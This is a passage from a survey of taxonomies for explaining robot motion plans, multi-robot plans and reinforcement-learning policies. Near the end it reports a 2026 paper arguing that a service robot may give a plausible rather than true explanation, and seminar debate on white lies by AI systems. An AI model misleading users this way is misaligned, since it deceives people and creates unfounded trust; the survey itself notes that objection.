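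Explanations of robot motion also serve four purposes: they help developers find and fix faults, guide changes to the robot or its surroundings, help lay users decide whether to trust a robot and take responsibility for it, and let people help the planner, for instance by suggesting a starting guess where it tends to fail.

Constraint, parameter, design and environment explanations are all counterfactual, because each gives a change that would have produced the expected result. They differ only in what the program may change. If the parcel is 15 centimetres out of reach, the explanation could be that the target should be closer, that the arm should be longer or that someone should move the shelf, so one obstacle fits three categories. Brandão and colleagues acknowledge that environment explanations are closely related to cost and constraint explanations, and they stipulate that removing a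 collision constraint counts as an environment explanation. The division is still useful, because moving a shelf and redesigning an arm are jobs for different people.

A clarification corrects the question rather than explaining the planner's choice. Such corrections are needed because people find it hard to draw a feasible trajectory by hand.

### From the expected path to an answer

For "Why A rather than B?", one of the prototypes works as follows:

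1. The person sets a few points along the path they expected, and the program joins them into a trajectory $\xi_B$.
2. If $\xi_B$ breaks a constraint, the program looks for a feasible trajectory close to it:

$$\xi_C = \arg\min_{\xi}\; C[\xi] + \alpha\sum_{t}\lVert \xi(t)-\xi_B(t)\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to all constraints.}$$

3. If $\xi_B$ was feasible, it serves as $\xi_C$.
4. If the planner's trajectory $\xi_A$ has a lower cost than $\xi_C$, the program gives that as the reason.
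5. Otherwise, it reports that the planner would have needed a starting guess closer to $\xi_C$.

The constant $\alpha$ determines how closely $\xi_C$ has to follow the person's suggestion. The 2020 definition of a successful explanation failed when the person's alternative was better than the planner's choice, and the last step covers this case.

Brandão and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot reaching for a handle. They posed as a user who expected a frontal approach and chose a path with a slight collision. The program offered a feasible version and reported that the original had a lower cost. It didn't show where the user's path would have collided, which some roboticists who later saw the example wanted to know.

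When the planner fails, another prototype solves the problem again with every combination of constraints, or $2^n$ problems for $n$ constraints. In a test where the robot had to grasp a water tap, the prototype reported that the task would be feasible if the speed constraint were dropped and the target moved 0.15 metres. This resembles a minimal correction, except that a target can move by any distance, whereas the hospital robot either delivers the parcel or doesn't. The program also weighs the cost of the new movement against the number of constraints it keeps, so it may not drop as few constraints as possible.

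The time-budget example involved a planner that samples at random. Given 10 seconds to plan a reach for a shelf, the planner returned a path around one side of a table, but the user had expected a path around the other. The program reran the planner with a much longer limit and stopped it after about 30 seconds, when its path came close enough to the expected one. The program then explained that the planner had too little time the first time and would have found the expected path in 30 seconds. Because the samples are random, another run might need more or less time, so the 30 seconds is better read as an estimate.

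### What roboticists thought of the answers

In an online questionnaire, 29 roboticists with at least a year of experience in motion planning rated four such explanations from 1 to 7: the clarification, the constraint explanation, the one about the starting guess and the one about time. The median rating was 6 for each. The roboticists were also asked whether the planners they already used gave satisfactory reasons for failure, and their median answer was 4, which is neutral.

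The gap between 6 and 4 is weak evidence. The 4 is a general rating of familiar software, while the 6s are for particular examples the researchers chose, and nobody compared an old and a new explanation of the same failure. The ratings also measure satisfaction rather than understanding. Nobody rated an explanation about the robot's design or its environment.

In written comments, three participants wanted the time explanation to say why the other path took longer to find, for example because of a narrow passage. Another three thought the planner should have tried several starting guesses by default, which would have made the explanation unnecessary.

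Later work has partly filled the gap on design and environment. The *Explainable robotics* page of the research group Civic and Responsible AI lists a 2025 method by Wu and Brandão that finds the smallest change to a robot's body that would make a task possible. In a user study, its explanations helped people understand the cause of a failure better than other methods did. Liu and Brandão (2024) developed two algorithms for explanations about moving objects, one of which was 4,000 times faster but had a slightly lower success rate. The same page summarises a 2021 study of path planning in which people found explanations based on changes to the map more satisfying than cost comparisons, and learned more from them. This difference is a reason to keep cost and environment as separate categories, even though both can answer the same question.

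### What experts say when they explain a planner

The taxonomy of six kinds came from a literature review and the researchers' own reflection. *How experts explain motion planner output*, a companion paper by Brandão, Canal and colleagues, derived categories from what experts wrote. Both studies had 29 participants with a median of four years' experience and used the same examples, so the two papers probably report on the same people. Only one participant worked in industry.

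The experts' answers fell into four types. Thirteen explanations were about the method (the planner got stuck, or a parameter had the wrong value) and 17 were about the problem (the space is cluttered, or two constraints conflict). Six described something to show, such as the places where the expected path becomes impossible. The fourth type covered cases where nobody knew the reason. Showing something is a format, while method and problem are kinds of content, so a picture of two conflicting constraints would fit both the second and third types.

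The answers, and therefore the resulting list, depended on how the researchers asked. When they asked for typical reasons for failure, most answers were about the method. When they asked what explanations would be useful, many were about the problem or suggested a picture. Specific examples then brought out new reasons, including chance and objects hidden from view.

The experts also wanted explanations of why planning took so long, why the cost wasn't lower, and why two constraints conflict, none of which the earlier taxonomy covered. Explaining why two constraints conflict means explaining an explanation. One participant called runtime "usually a symptom, not a cause". Seven of the 29 wanted explanations to suggest what to change.

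### Planning for many robots

When several robots share a building, the reason for one robot's path may be another robot's task. Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, built a taxonomy for this case in two stages. They first interviewed four experts for about an hour each. Two worked on warehouses, one on mining, construction and transport, and one on computer games. They then drafted categories, built three simple explanation programs, and sent a questionnaire to ten more experts, who explained three examples in their own words, criticised the programs' answers, and suggested changes to the draft. The researchers stopped recruiting when new participants no longer added anything new.

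One of the programs illustrates what is new when there are several robots. It gives each robot's task a weight and searches for the lowest weight at which a robot would get the path the person expected. In the hospital, a robot carrying linen might wait at the corridor door because another is carrying blood. The program would report how important the linen would have to be for the robot carrying it to go first.

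The finished taxonomy has 23 questions in five groups, which concern:

- the plan, such as why one robot waited for another;
- the metric, such as why the plan isn't optimal;
- consistency, such as why an area is always congested;
- the algorithm, such as why it takes so long;
- the design of the system, with the single question of why it needs so many robots.

The explanations form four groups. Plan-based explanations describe how robots interfere with one another, including chains in which one delay causes the next. Problem-based explanations refer to the map, the constraints, the metric or the number of robots. Algorithm-based explanations refer to anything from a parameter to a software bug. Execution-based explanations cover a robot that breaks down or moves more slowly than planned.

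The likely users of explanations depend on the industry. Warehouse engineers might want to know why robots are stuck, layout designers where to put a packing station, and managers why a figure they care about can't be improved. Developers would use explanations to find bugs. The participant from mining and transport doubted that people working beside robots need explanations most, and thought it was more urgent for robots to move as people expect.

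Explanations had to work for hundreds of robots and for planners that replan constantly. They also had to cover planners that don't guarantee the best plan, or any plan, because most real systems use them. Participants therefore expected the true reason to lie most often in the algorithm. The 2020 table of audiences assigns that kind of explanation only to algorithm designers, which would leave warehouse engineers without it. Participants also wanted the level of detail to suit the user, and wanted explanations to identify the core event that set off a jam and the other robots a decision affected.

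### Explaining decisions that agents reach jointly

In the systems above, one planner usually knows the whole problem. Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, consider agents that each know only some of the costs and reach a decision by exchanging messages. Suppose three hospital robots have agreed that robot A will use the corridor early, and a nurse asks why it doesn't go later. Robot A collects the costs of every constraint that the change would affect, asking other robots for any it doesn't know. The explanation compares the two totals. With the numbers from an example by Rachmut and colleagues, it looks like this:

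| Robot A's choice | Cost shared with robot B | Cost shared with robot C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Late | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Let $\sigma$ be the joint decision, $\hat\sigma$ the same decision with the nurse's change, and $F$ the constraints that involve robot A. The explanation may list only some of them, $\hat F \subseteq F$, for the alternative. It is valid if

$$\sum_{f\in F} f(\sigma) \;\le\; \sum_{f\in \hat F} f(\hat\sigma).$$

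The cost shared with robot C is 3, which is already more than 2, so the program can leave out robot B and report that going late would have a cost of at least 3.

If no change to $k$ or fewer decisions would improve the joint solution, every question about at most $k$ decisions has a valid explanation. Questions about more than $k$ decisions may not have one. Rachmut and colleagues tested meeting schedules that no single change could improve, using questions that proposed the best alternative for three to nine decisions at once. A valid explanation existed in 78 to 86 per cent of cases. In the rest, the proposed schedule was better than the actual one. As under the 2020 definition, a person who has found an improvement gets no valid explanation. The comparison also keeps everyone else's decisions fixed, whereas the restriction method for single planners lets the rest of the plan adapt.

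Rachmut and colleagues analysed answers from 127 of the 130 people they recruited for a user study. Each person compared two explanations of why two meetings weren't scheduled at other times. When one explanation cited two people's preferences and the other cited three, 64 per cent found the shorter one easier to understand. When the longer one cited four, 81 per cent did. The researchers tested only length, and they asked which explanation seemed easier without checking whether people had understood it. The preference for brevity also conflicts with the views of the 2022 experts, who criticised examples that left out affected robots. Both preferences may be sound, because someone who wants to know when to attend a meeting needs less information than someone repairing a warehouse.

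*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a more demanding test of explanations for agents that learned to act without a central controller. Participants saw a map on which a task had failed, read which conditions the agents hadn't met, and predicted what would happen on another map. Explanations that covered several agents and marked what was uncertain led to better predictions than a baseline that described each agent separately.

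### Which categories carry over

Most of these categories have a counterpart in planning with discrete actions.

| Category for motion or several robots | Nearest counterpart for plans |
|---|---|
| Cost | Comparison with a rival plan |
| Constraint | Minimal conflict or correction |
| Environment | Excuse |
| Algorithm parameter | Algorithm-based explanation |
| Execution | Replanning questions of Fox and colleagues |
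| Chain of events between robots | Causal links within one plan |
| Robot design | None |
| Clarification | None |

Robot design has no counterpart because the table of actions leaves out the robot's body, including the length of its arm. A modeller could add a fact such as "the arm reaches the top shelf", and an excuse could then change it. The model therefore lacks a level of detail, but the reasoning would be the same if that detail were added.

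Clarification has no counterpart because the restriction method makes it largely unnecessary. The person only has to choose an action, whereas someone asking about a trajectory has to supply the whole movement.

Some categories of plan explanation are hard to apply to robot motion. A trajectory has no separate steps with preconditions and effects, so there are no causal links to trace. An explanation could in principle correct a person's beliefs, for instance that the robot fits through a gap. But Brandão and colleagues doubt that this is practical, because a program can't easily tell which obstacles or constraints a person is unaware of.

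*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) applies belief correction to robots, using foundation models to explain unexpected behaviour and suggest how to recover. It leaves actions that are possible in theory but not in practice to future work. An example is a parcel that, according to the table, the robot can load, but that its arm can't reach. Explaining this case requires both the table and the motion planner.

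*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) describes how to generate explanations of a robot's movement from camera images and the robot's predicted path. These explanations are meant to help people anticipate what the robot will do, so they can be useful before anyone asks a question. That makes them hard to place in a taxonomy based on questions such as "Why did you fail?" and "Why A rather than B?"

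### Whether users and formal definitions give the same categories

The two 2021 papers can be compared fairly directly because they share three authors and cover the same kind of planner. Both separate reasons in the problem from reasons in the algorithm. However, the experts' problem type groups together costs, constraints, obstacles and the robot's body, while the formal taxonomy separates them because a program has to search through different changes for each. The experts also added pictures and unknown reasons, for which the formal taxonomy has no category.

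The 2022 taxonomy's categories of plan, problem and algorithm are very similar in name to the 2020 survey's algorithm, model and plan, but differ partly in meaning. In the survey, a plan-based explanation is usually a summary of the plan, whereas in the 2022 taxonomy it is an account of how robots get in one another's way.

Muppasani, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *maPO*, define a formal vocabulary for a multi-robot planner's record of collisions, alerts and changes of plan, and list eight questions that must be answerable with it. Only two are "why" questions: why a robot had to wait or take another route, and why the planner chose that robot to change its plan. Both are close to questions on the experts' list. The others are about facts in the record, such as which robots received an alert. None of the eight covers congestion, whether the plan is optimal, or why one algorithm works better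 than another. In a study with 25 participants, people preferred the generated explanations to the raw data 94 per cent of the time. This shows that sentences are easier to read than logs, but it doesn't show that the eight questions are the right ones.

The user-derived taxonomies are less independent of the formal ones than they seem, because the researchers who grouped the experts' examples already knew the literature on explainable planning. The 2022 study also converted every other type of question into a "why" question. For example, "What should I change to get this behaviour?" became "Why did I not get this behaviour?", with the required change as the explanation. Neither study reports whether independent coders would have grouped the answers the same way.

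The participants were also experts in planning algorithms, and other people ask different questions. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) collected 1,893 questions about household robots from 100 people and sorted them into 12 categories with 70 subcategories. Many weren't "why" questions, and self-described novices asked different questions from more experienced users. These participants asked relatively few questions about how a robot would handle a difficult situation or make sure it was acting correctly, yet they ranked these questions as the most important. The 2021 and 2022 taxonomies define explanations as answers to "why" questions about what a planner has produced, so they don't cover questions about what a robot would do in a situation that hasn't arisen.

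## Attempts to join planning, reinforcement learning and robotics in one scheme

The taxonomies for plans and robot motion assume a planner that works from a description of the problem. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and it may never have such a description. A hospital robot that learned its routes this way could store its policy as a neural network, with no table of actions for a nurse to check. Researchers who explain learned policies have therefore created their own taxonomies. The 2024 Dagstuhl seminar tried to combine these taxonomies with ideas from planning, robotics and cognitive science.

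### Taxonomies for learned behaviour

In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) sorted 49 papers by the part of the learning agent each explains. Feature importance explanations identify what in the current state led to an action, such as the lift being out of service. Policy-level explanations describe long-term behaviour, for instance by showing a few typical journeys. The third category, "learning process and MDP", covers the experiences that shaped the policy and the parts of the Markov decision process (MDP), such as its rewards.

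That last category joins two different subjects. A bad delivery last month is part of the robot's history, while the reward for saving charge is part of its task. One method in the category splits the reward into types $c$, so that the value of an action $a$ in state $s$ also becomes a sum:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

$Q$ is the expected total reward if the agent takes the action and then follows its policy. Suppose the robot loses a point for each unit of charge it uses and more points for getting in people's way.

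| Route | Charge | Disturbance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | −9 | −3 | −12 |
| Ramp | −10 | −1 | −11 |

This robot takes the ramp, and the split shows that it accepts using more battery to avoid people. The split doesn't show which experiences led the robot to expect so much disturbance in the corridor. Milani and colleagues suggest combining such splits with methods that trace the estimates back to training data.

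Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and finds no consensus on a taxonomy. Some researchers borrow the local and global categories used for classifiers, while others separate explanations of what the agent perceives from explanations of how it chooses. Saulières classifies methods by what they explain (a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action) and how they explain it. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) divides methods into policies that people can read from the start, learning algorithms adapted to produce explanations, and analysis after training.

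The two surveys classify some of the same papers differently. CUSTARD, for example, trains an agent to build its policy as a decision tree. Milani and colleagues put it under feature importance, since each branch shows which features determined an action. Saulières puts it under policies, since the tree is the whole policy, but acknowledges that it also explains single actions. Both placements are reasonable, so anyone comparing the surveys' totals would first have to re-sort the papers.

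Saulières counts 176 works on policies, 90 on actions and only 13 on sequences, and suspects that the habits of classifier research are responsible. The survey covers reinforcement learning, so the low number for sequences doesn't mean that few researchers explain plans. It is also unclear where a plan would fit in this classification, because a plan is a sequence of actions but also the planner's complete solution, as a policy is in reinforcement learning.

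### How the seminar worked

The seminar report by Baier and colleagues lists 27 participants. The organisers first grouped them by research community (planning, reinforcement learning, robotics, and cognitive science with neuroscience) and gave every group five questions:

- What is sequential decision-making?
- What about it needs explaining?
- How can a system explain it?
- How should researchers measure the explanations?
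- What makes the subject distinctive?

The groups didn't follow this list closely. The planning group discussed what to explain, how to explain it and how to evaluate the result. The reinforcement learning group also discussed who the users are and what they want. The organisers' summary puts users under "how", so it has no separate category for audience, which is one of the two main scales in the 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues. The robotics group's proposals appear only as rows in the summary tables.

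The planning group named the algorithm, the plan and the model as the things to explain. The survey had used the same three categories, but mainly for the content of explanations. The group expanded explaining the model to include showing that it is correct and concise, and justifying its level of detail. It also separated producing an explanation's content from communicating it, so a picture and a sentence with the same content are classified together. Its content categories overlap, however. It lists "contrastive and counterfactual explanations" separately from "model information", although "Without the card, the robot can't use the corridor" is both.

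### Agent, environment and task

The reinforcement learning group started from the categories of Milani and colleagues and from its two axes of locality (states and time). The axes separate things that Saulières's "policy" target combines, such as a rule about single moments and a summary of the robot's behaviour over whole deliveries. But an influential training example doesn't fit naturally on either axis. The robot may have had the experience months before the decision, in a different state, and the definitions of the axes don't specify whether to measure the decision or the evidence that explains it.

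The group then proposed three components:

- The agent produces actions in response to its own state and its latest observation.
- The environment produces observations in response to its own state and the latest action.
- The task describes the agent's goal.

In the hospital, these are the robot's decision-making system, the building with its doors and lift, and the delivery. Other objects of explanation come from combining them. A record of a journey involves all three, and a counterfactual question might be how the robot's route would change if the task changed.

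The group also used this scheme to define its subject, counting a problem as sequential only if the environment has more than one possible state. Its test case was the bandit, a repeated choice between options with unknown payouts. A bandit counts if its payouts drift over time, but not if they are fixed, because the environment then has a single state.

This conflicts with the definition in the organisers' summary, which requires related decisions, where earlier ones can influence later ones. The ordinary bandit problem meets that definition because, even with fixed payouts, a sensible player uses earlier results to choose the next machine. The summary also includes the example of a doctor who needs an explanation of several successive automated diagnoses, with no policy or reward. Whether such cases belong in the taxonomy depends on which definition applies.

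### Starting from the person's role

The fourth group, which included psychologists and computer scientists, began with the person who needs the explanation. It used SAFE-AI, a framework that group member Lindsay Sanneman had developed with Julie Shah from research on situation awareness. People need to perceive the relevant facts, understand them and predict what will happen next. For a nurse waiting for a parcel, these needs might become the questions "Where is the robot?", "Why is it still at the depot?" and "When will it get here?" Only the second is a "why" question, so this approach covers requests that most taxonomies of plan explanations leave out.

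A designer would first identify the context and the person's role. The person may be commanding a team of robots, taking advice from an expert system or teaching a robot a new skill. The designer would then identify the task and the goals, separating the person's goals from the system's, and finally consider how all of these change over time. An explanation can identify which earlier action caused an outcome or describe what the system predicts will happen.

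The group didn't agree on what a goal is. Some members thought a reward function could express it, while others preferred a symbolic description of the states a person wants. The group also noted that several contexts can apply at once. For example, a nurse who is waiting for a parcel while teaching the robot a new route has two roles, and the scheme doesn't specify which should determine the explanation.

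### Three things to explain

The organisers combined the proposals into three categories of things that may need explaining: the decision sequence and the factors behind it, the algorithm, and the environment. The environment includes the real world, the system's model of it, and any differences between them. The groups filled these categories differently.

| Group | Decision sequence | Algorithm | Environment |
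|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Actions, plans and policies; a plan's validity and fit with preferences | Search, rules of thumb, replanning | The model, including other agents and the user |
| Reinforcement learning | Single decisions, longer behaviour, whole policies, influential training data | Learning and execution | Transitions, rewards, discounting of future rewards |
| Robotics | Beliefs, actions down to the level of motor signals, plans, goals, failures | Faults in perception, reasoning and control | Physical limits, sensors, motors, memory, power |
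| Cognitive science | Past, present and possible future states; changing goals | How the system works | Little beyond modelling users |

The three categories are broad enough to include work that the 2020 survey excluded, such as changes of goal, but they overlap. The organisers list the reward function among the factors behind a decision sequence, while the reinforcement learning group puts rewards under the environment, although its own scheme had made the task a separate component. A robot's failure to deliver a parcel could belong in any of the three categories, depending on whether a bad decision, a programming error or a weak motor caused it. If the categories describe what needs explaining, the failure should belong in only one of them, whatever its cause. Sorting it by cause classifies the content of the explanation instead.

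The answers to "how" didn't produce matching categories either. According to the summary, an explanation program has to choose what to explain, take account of the task, the user, the system's goals and other context, and pick a strategy. This is a reasonable specification, but it doesn't divide explanations into kinds. The organisers called the taxonomy a first sketch, and participants' most common regret was having no time to work out the details. The report doesn't describe any attempt to sort published explanations using the taxonomy.

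### Explanations on request and unprompted

The robotics group called explanations "proactive" when a robot offers them unprompted rather than on request. A working group in the second half of the seminar used "proactive" for explanations of future actions and "reactive" for explanations of past ones. These are separate distinctions, as the hospital robot shows.

| Time of the action | Someone asks | Nobody asks |
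|---|---|---|
| Future | A nurse asks why the robot is about to take the corridor | The robot announces that it will take the corridor because the lift is out of service |
| Past | A nurse asks why the robot fetched the card | The robot explains that it is late because the card reader failed |

Reading an explanation takes effort, so the working group wanted systems to offer one only when its benefit outweighs that effort. A system might explain an action that it can't reverse or whose outcomes differ greatly in value. It might also explain a choice between nearly equal actions, which may look arbitrary. If the choice really is arbitrary, as when the hospital robot loads the parcel before fetching the card, there is no satisfying reason to give. Systems could also learn when to explain from records of when people asked questions or took over the controls.

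Explaining unexpected behaviour is the obvious application, but the working group thought that detecting such behaviour might not be feasible, because the system would need information about what the person expected. Comparing the robot's behaviour with its past behaviour works only if the robot often visits similar states and acts differently in them, and these conditions seldom occur together.

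*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) is somewhat more optimistic. In scenarios with a robot helping to clean a kitchen, people wanted explanations more when an action surprised them, and they preferred short ones that gave the robot's intention and the relevant circumstances. The paper also proposes an algorithm for identifying surprising actions. The study supports using surprise as a trigger for explanations, but it left testing the explanation methods on real robots and with a broader range of users to future work, so the working group's doubts about detection remain.

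Unexpected outcomes are easier to detect, and the working group suggested watching for a large change in expected reward from one state to the next. Suppose an open corridor door is worth 10 points to the robot and a failed card reader is worth 0. If the reader fails one time in ten, the expected value before the attempt is 9, so a failure lowers it by 9 points and a success raises it by only 1. But if the reader fails half the time, either result changes the value by 5 points, although neither is surprising. A program should therefore check the probability of an outcome as well as the change in value. Both checks depend on the model, which may not include hazards such as a wet floor.

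### Evaluation without a scoreboard

The planning group wanted to judge explanations by understanding, trust, satisfaction and formal guarantees. To test understanding, it suggested checking whether people could solve a similar problem themselves or explain the solution to someone else. For example, after telling a nurse why the robot took the corridor, researchers could ask which route it will take once the lift is running. This is a harder test than the satisfaction ratings common in the field. The robotics group added that researchers should measure whether a person needed an explanation at that moment.

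User studies of any kind are still uncommon in research on explaining reinforcement learning. Saulières counts 238 papers directly about the topic, and 55 of them (about 23 per cent) included a user study.

A working group on evaluation separated studies with people, studies that use data or models of people, and measurements that need neither, such as speed. Studies with people are expensive, and the participants may not know whether a decision was good. The group's example was move 37 by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The move looked like a mistake at first but later proved brilliant. Someone rating an explanation of the move during the game might have given the explanation a low score because the move seemed bad.

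The group proposed an "xAI gym", a shared set of software for experiments. A researcher would choose a problem, an agent, an event that triggers the explanation, the explanation's purpose and format, the algorithm that produces it and a way to evaluate it. These choices form a faceted classification of experiments, which readers could use to check whether two studies tested comparable things.

The group warned that researchers might use such a tool to compete for higher scores instead of learning about explanations. It thought this had happened elsewhere in AI and would be hard to avoid. Its design would chart several characteristics instead of giving a single score, which makes ranking harder, but researchers could still tune a method to look good on the chart. The organisers also suggested investigating language models as substitutes for human judges. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution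 Traces* (2026) uses both language models and human judges to rate explanations for faithfulness, completeness, language and overall satisfaction. A model can compare an explanation with a record of what happened, but its satisfaction rating only predicts how people would react.

### The 2026 overview

The five organisers developed these ideas in the overview that Baier and colleagues presented at AAAI, a major AI conference, in January 2026. The overview keeps the three things to explain, with some changes. For example, its list for planning (states, actions, plans, goals and failures) closely resembles the robotics group's entry in the seminar report.

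The boldest claim by Baier and colleagues is that every explanation method they discuss could in principle apply in the other subfields. Reinforcement learning researchers have worked hard on summarising policies, but planning researchers have done less on summarising plans, although a plan with hundreds of steps needs it too. Planning researchers developed model reconciliation, which hardly anyone has used for learned policies, even though the users of those policies can also have false beliefs. Baier and colleagues blame the division into subfields for this lack of exchange.

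The examples are convincing, but what is possible "in principle" can be difficult in practice. Model reconciliation needs facts from the system's model to compare with the person's beliefs. Nashed and colleagues point out that a neural network policy doesn't represent its rewards and transitions explicitly, so an explanation program can't read them from it. A program could learn a separate model of the agent and explain that, but the explanation would be only as reliable as that model. Conversely, a method that searches for influential training data can't explain a planner with a handwritten table, because the planner has no training data. The overview partly attributes the subfields' different interests to the information available to their systems.

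Evidence that an explanation works may also transfer less well than the method that produced it. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) argues that robots are intrinsically harder to explain because they act physically and people attribute human qualities to them. An explanation that helped users of a scheduling program might therefore need a new user study before a hospital robot gives it, even if the calculation is identical.

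No taxonomy of the scope that Baier and colleagues call for appears to have followed by early December 2026.

### The nearest candidate

The closest recent scheme is the taxonomy Nashed and colleagues published in July 2025, which covers only Markov decision processes. It defines a type of explanation for each of their four types of cause. Formally, a $Y$-type explanation cites a set of variables $X \subseteq Y$, so a reward-type explanation cites only rewards.

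The taxonomy classifies explanations only by the component of the decision process they cite. Its categories are less separate than the definition suggests, because explanations based on current features and those based on future states use the same variables. "The corridor is empty" could be either, depending on whether it describes the present or the future. An explanation that cites both a reward and a probability doesn't fit any single type.

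The taxonomy's main weakness as a general scheme is that it has no type for the algorithm, for a person's false beliefs or for the absence of a plan, so it can't classify the question "Why not do both errands?" It is useful within its range, because a programmer can use each type to work out which variables to test. Nashed and colleagues didn't measure whether independent people would assign the same explanations to the same types.

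Other recent schemes start from different problems. *From Features to Actions* (2026) separates systems that make one prediction from agents that repeatedly observe, reason and act, often by calling software tools. This separation is close to the seminar's distinction between single and sequential decisions. For agents, the scheme treats the whole record of states, actions and observations as the thing to be explained, rather than a single output. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* classifies how an agent behaves when its knowledge does or doesn't match what it finds in its environment. It sorts behaviour rather than explanations, but it would cover a case that model reconciliation handles badly, in which the robot believes the lift is broken and the nurse knows it works.

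*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) proposes categories for any application, including whether an explanation has to report the system's actual reasoning. It argues that a service robot may do better with a plausible explanation that its user will accept than with the true one. Milani and colleagues warn against such explanations because they can create unfounded trust. The seminar also left open when a system may tell a white lie, and participants pointed out that omission can count as lying. By that standard, even the smallest explanation in model reconciliation is suspect, because it deliberately leaves a person's harmless false beliefs uncorrected.

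## Why there is no comprehensive taxonomy: the arguments tested

Five arguments could explain why nobody has produced the unified taxonomy that Baier and colleagues asked for. They concern the principles of division, the variety of decision problems, the lack of an agreed standard for explanations, the separation of research communities, and the pace of change in AI. An obstacle is one of principle if researchers who had plenty of time and wanted to cooperate would still face it. Otherwise it is one of circumstance.

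### One explanation in many categories

According to the first argument, nobody can combine the published schemes because they divide explanations by different principles, so the same explanation falls into a different category in each scheme.

Suppose a nurse who thinks the lift is running asks "Why not take the lift?", and the robot replies "The lift is out of service."

| Scheme | Category of the reply | How the category could change |
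|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues, by content | Model-based | – |
| Chakraborti and colleagues, by effect on the listener | Corrects a belief | Aids reasoning, if the nurse knew about the lift but hadn't made the connection |
| Fox and colleagues | Why didn't you do something else? | Why do I need to replan, if the lift fails during a delivery |
| Čyras and colleagues | Contrastive | Attributive, if the question is "Why take the corridor?" |
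| Krarup and colleagues | Why not use this action? | Why this action rather than that one, if the nurse also mentions the corridor |
| Göbelbecker and colleagues | None, because a plan exists | Excuse, if the staff want both errands on one charge |
| Nashed and colleagues | Feature of the current state | None, if the modeller treats the lift as fixed context |
| Milani and colleagues | Feature importance | – |
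| Brandão and colleagues | Environment | Constraint, if the planner stores the closure as a rule |
| Brandao and colleagues | Problem-based | Execution-based, if the lift stops with a robot inside |
| Baier and colleagues | Decision sequence | Environment, if the nurse asks about the lift itself |

Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The categories in the middle column describe different aspects of the reply, so it can be model-based, contrastive and about the environment at the same time.

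The right-hand column is a bigger problem because, even within a single scheme, the sentence changes category when the question, the listener or the modeller's description of the lift changes. A taxonomy therefore has to classify an explanation together with its question and listener. Two people who sort sentences without this context may disagree even if they use the same definitions.

A faceted classification deals with the middle column by giving each principle its own scale. A simple version could have these five:

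- the thing explained (decision sequence, algorithm or environment);
- the audience (end user, domain designer or algorithm designer);
- the question (why this, why not that, why no plan, or why replan);
- the scope (local or global);
- whether anyone asked for the explanation.

This gives 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 144 combinations, but not all of them make sense. If there is no plan, there is no decision sequence to explain, which rules out 12. "Why replan now?" is about one moment, which rules out its 18 global combinations. Of the 114 left, 57 are for explanations that nobody requested. If an unrequested explanation answers no question, those 57 shrink to 18, and the total falls to 75. Someone could dispute each of these rules. For example, an unrequested explanation might still answer a question that the nurse was about to ask.

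Empty combinations do little harm. Some can never be filled, such as an explanation of a plan that doesn't exist, but others are informative because they show what nobody has worked on yet.

A more serious problem is that the 144 combinations are too coarse. "The lift is out of service" and "The ramp plan costs 10 and the corridor plan costs 9" fall into the same combination, since both answer a nurse's "why not" question about one decision. Separating them requires two more scales, one for the content (algorithm, model or plan) and one for whether the explanation corrects a false belief. This raises the number of combinations to 864, but only the 19 terms on the seven scales need definitions. Writing 19 careful definitions is manageable, so this obstacle is one of circumstance.

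### Different problems contain different things to explain

A scheme that sorts explanations by what they explain needs a list of things to explain, and the list seems to depend on the problem. The hospital robot's table includes preconditions and costs. A Markov decision process has rewards and probabilities, a robot arm's trajectory has no separate steps, and a learned policy has training data. On this argument, each kind of problem needs its own taxonomy. Brandao and colleagues built a separate taxonomy for teams of robots, which they called a first step.

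*Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly describes "why not" questions and model reconciliation as "tied to planners whose actions and states are discrete and labeled". It concludes that these methods don't transfer to its own planner, which uses Monte Carlo tree search in a continuous and uncertain world. By contrast, Baier and colleagues had written a few months earlier that no method they discussed is in principle confined to one subfield.

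The evidence supports Baier and colleagues on "why not" questions. The prototypes of Brandão and colleagues answer such questions about continuous trajectories, and An and colleagues answer dispatchers' questions about a planner that uses Monte Carlo tree search. The lunar rover paper has a stronger case on model reconciliation, because that method needs separate facts to compare. But the category can still apply when the method can't be used. For example, if an engineer thinks a gap between two rocks is wide enough for the rover, telling them the gap's true width corrects a belief, however the program selected that fact.

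A shared taxonomy could therefore use broad categories at the top, such as the agent, environment and task proposed at the 2024 Dagstuhl seminar, and subdivide them for each kind of problem. Baier and colleagues also cite methods that switch between explaining a robot's tasks and its movements, so one system can provide both levels of explanation.

The broad categories, however, give little information. "Environment" covers both a locked door and an unreliable card reader, so a programmer who knows only that an explanation belongs there can't tell what to compute. The detailed categories will differ as long as the problems do. This part of the obstacle rules out a single detailed list in principle, but it doesn't rule out a common upper level.

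### No agreed account of a good explanation

Sorting explanations seems to require knowing what an explanation is, and researchers disagree about what a good one has to do. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) divides philosophical theories of explanation into two groups. Non-pragmatic theories define an explanation as the correct answer to a why-question, while pragmatic theories define it as a good answer for a particular speaker to give a particular audience. In one of the paper's examples, a small boy asks a biomedical researcher why his brother has Down's syndrome. The correct answer would be no use to him, because he couldn't understand it. The difficulty with pragmatic theories is that an answer could satisfy its audience without being true. If the only aim were to make doctors trust a diagnosis, the paper argues, they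 could just as well be hypnotised.

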